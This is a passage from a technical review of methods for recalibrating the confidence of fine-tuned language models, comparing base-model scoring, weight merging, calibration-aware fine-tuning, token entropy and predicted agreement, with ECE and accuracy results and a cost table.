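DiCal did nearly as well as a temperature fitted with labels, which reached 0.015 for the Llama model and 0.023 for the Qwen model. SupportCal beat DACA on all 12 models tested on medical questions, lowering the average ECE from 0.067 to 0.051, though a third of that gain came from one model, Gemma 3 4B. On maths questions, the average fell from 0.078 to 0.057 across seven models. Both methods inherit the base model's errors, and neither paper tests free-form answers.

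### Letting the base model score the answer

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of disagreement by having the base model score the tuned model's answer. The confidence is the average probability the base model gives to the answer's tokens. This replaces agreement rather than repairing it, but it works for free-form answers and needs no labels. Compared with the tuned models' own token probabilities, it lowered ECE on TriviaQA from 0.173 to 0.031 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.341 to 0.112 for Qwen2.5 7B. ECE also fell on Natural Questions but stayed above 0.23 for all three models in the study. Average token probability is only loosely related to the chance that an answer is right, because many predictable words can keep the average high even when a name is wrong.

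They also trained a linear map from the tuned model's last internal state to the base model's, using unlabelled questions. The base model's output layer then turns the result into probabilities, so the rest of the base model doesn't have to be run. This worked nearly as well as running the full base model, with an average ECE of 0.186 over all models and datasets, compared with 0.164. Tuning had therefore not erased the information behind the base model's confidence.

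The map also worked after each stage of tuning. For Olmo 2 7B on TriviaQA, the ECE of the model's own token probabilities was 0.163 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after RLVR. With the map, the ECE was 0.058, 0.027 and 0.031.

Another option is to mix the two models' weights, which *EpiCaR* (2026) writes as

θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ_base + λθ_tuned

where θ stands for a model's weights and λ is between 0 and 1. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) finds that this can recover calibration while maintaining or even improving accuracy, which a temperature can't do. Merging requires the base model's weights, and choosing λ for the best calibration requires labelled questions.

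### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Further training can change the probabilities themselves. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) took four models tuned with DPO or RLHF and trained them with log loss on the letters of the right answers to 3,000 multiple-choice questions. They then tested the models on 2,000 other questions. Log loss favours calibration, so this training should reduce overconfidence unless the models overfit.

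| Model | ECE before | With a fitted temperature | After fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3% → 64.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4% → 44.8% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1% → 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3% → 65.1% |

Fine-tuning preserved the models' general helpfulness reasonably well. GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned models' responses to those of the original models in 46 to 62 per cent of cases.

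A second version also trained the models on the text of the questions and added a penalty for miscalibration. Accuracy on the test questions rose to between 60 and 85 per cent, but ECE was higher than with the first version, at 0.05 to 0.10. Xiao, Hou and colleagues attribute this to an accuracy threshold above which, they say, perfect calibration is impossible. But a model with any accuracy can have an ECE of zero if its confidence always equals that accuracy, so the threshold can at most describe what a particular model and training method achieve.

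A later comparison did not reproduce the strong results. Jin and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the original method, applied it to the same four models with 2,000 training questions. ECE was near 0.24 for all of them afterwards. For some models, accuracy rose much more than in the first study (from 44.7 to 56.4 per cent for Vicuna), so training may have continued past the point where log loss protects calibration. The method seems to depend heavily on its settings.

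The paper's method, CALM, trains on correct answers while adjusting the loss to keep predictions on held-out questions as spread out as possible. After training on general instructions, Mistral's ECE on exam questions fell from 0.335 to 0.082, but its accuracy also fell, from 59.8 to 51.6 per cent. Because CALM spreads out predictions without using information about which ones are wrong, it can go too far and make the model underconfident.

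Jin and colleagues also tested free-form answers, using each meaning's share of the samples as the confidence, which is the measure closest to agreement. They trained on one set of trivia questions and tested on another. The average calibration error over the four models was 0.085 before training. CALM reduced it to 0.067, while the older method, calibration-aware fine-tuning, raised it to 0.111 with its best settings.

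### Supervised training after reinforcement learning

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) applied a similar idea to Qwen3 4B, whose last training stage was reinforcement learning. They gave it further supervised training on seven tasks and compared this with GRPO and DPO on the same data. For the four classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. For maths and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes".

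| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

GRPO and DPO reduced ECE too, mostly because accuracy rose. Only supervised training clearly improved both calibration and discrimination.

Training the model on the maths dataset's own solutions lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 92.5 to 83.1 per cent, while training it on correct solutions it had written itself raised accuracy to 94.6 per cent. Trivia accuracy without supporting documents still fell slightly, from 54.2 to 52.5 per cent.

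Xie, Liu and Yao then had the model look up documents before answering a trivia question whenever the confidence was below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25 to 31 per cent, because most confidences were near 0 or 1. After supervised training, the same change raised the share from 2 to 84 per cent, so a developer could use the threshold to control how often the model looked up documents.

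For the classification tasks, this is evidence that sampled agreement would be better calibrated, since the label's probability is the agreement rate at temperature 1. For maths and trivia, we can be sure only that the self-assessment improved. Training a model on its own correct solutions could even make its samples agree more. The tests used the same seven tasks as the training, so the results may not carry over to other tasks.

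### Confidence from a single answer

A signal that doesn't depend on differences between samples can still work when all the samples agree. One example is token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens at each position in an answer. The average over positions gives a score for the whole answer. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.9998 and 0.996, ten samples would almost never show the difference, but the entropies are about 0.0019 and 0.026, which differ by a factor of about 14.

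Computing token entropy requires the model's token probabilities, which some developers don't reveal. Entropy also rises when the model splits probability between two wordings of the same answer. Token entropy did only a little better than chance in Liu's test on questions where all ten samples fell into one group. The probe that also used a second model's activations did much better on errors that every sample repeats, but it needed labelled answers.

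The other approach is to predict agreement without drawing the samples. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* trains a small classifier for this. For each unlabelled training question, the model writes one answer and at least one more to compare with it. The classifier takes the model's internal state at the end of the first answer as input and learns to predict whether the other answers will match it. A rising step function, fitted on separate questions, then corrects the classifier's scores. After that, each new question needs only one answer.

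The table shows averages over 36 combinations of model and dataset, with nine reasoning models. The classifier trained on five answers per question.

| Signal | Answers needed per new question | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 1 | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Predicted agreement | 1 | 0.084 | 0.708 |
| Measured agreement | 100 | 0.090 | 0.836 |
| Same method trained on correctness labels | 1 | 0.051 | 0.732 |

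Predicted agreement was about as well calibrated as measured agreement but much worse at ranking answers. Its low ECE probably comes partly from giving fewer extreme scores. The results were almost the same when the classifier used another model's representation of the question and answer, so the method also works for models whose internals are hidden. In the same study, confidence taken from base models was poorly calibrated, so BaseCal's results may not extend to reasoning models.

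The predictor learns from agreement, so it also learns agreement's faults. Its error in estimating correctness can be as large as its error in predicting agreement plus the difference between agreement and accuracy. For example, a perfect predictor of GPT-4.1's majority share on GPQA would be as overconfident as the share, and would give repeated mistakes the same high confidence as repeated right answers.

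### What each repair costs

| Repair | Labels | Access to the base model | Accuracy | Calibration tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted temperature, single or token-dependent | Reference answers | None | Greedy answers unchanged | Multiple-choice and free-form |
| DiCal | None | Its layers, during fitting | Unchanged | Multiple-choice only |
| SupportCal | None | Its probabilities and those of other base models, during fitting | Unchanged | Multiple-choice and sentiment labels |
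| BaseCal | None | The full model, or its output layer after training the map | Unchanged | Multiple-choice and free-form |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | 2,000 to 3,000 labelled questions | None | Up 1 to 4 points at first, from −10 to +12 in the later tests | Multiple-choice only at first, free-form later |
| CALM | Reference answers | None | Down 8 points in the worst case | Multiple-choice and free-form |
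| Supervised training after RL | Labelled questions | None | Up 4 points on average | Classification, and self-assessment of free-form answers |
| Token entropy | Only to convert it into a probability | None | Unchanged | Used for ranking free-form answers, not calibration |
| Predicted agreement | None | None | Unchanged | Maths and free-form |
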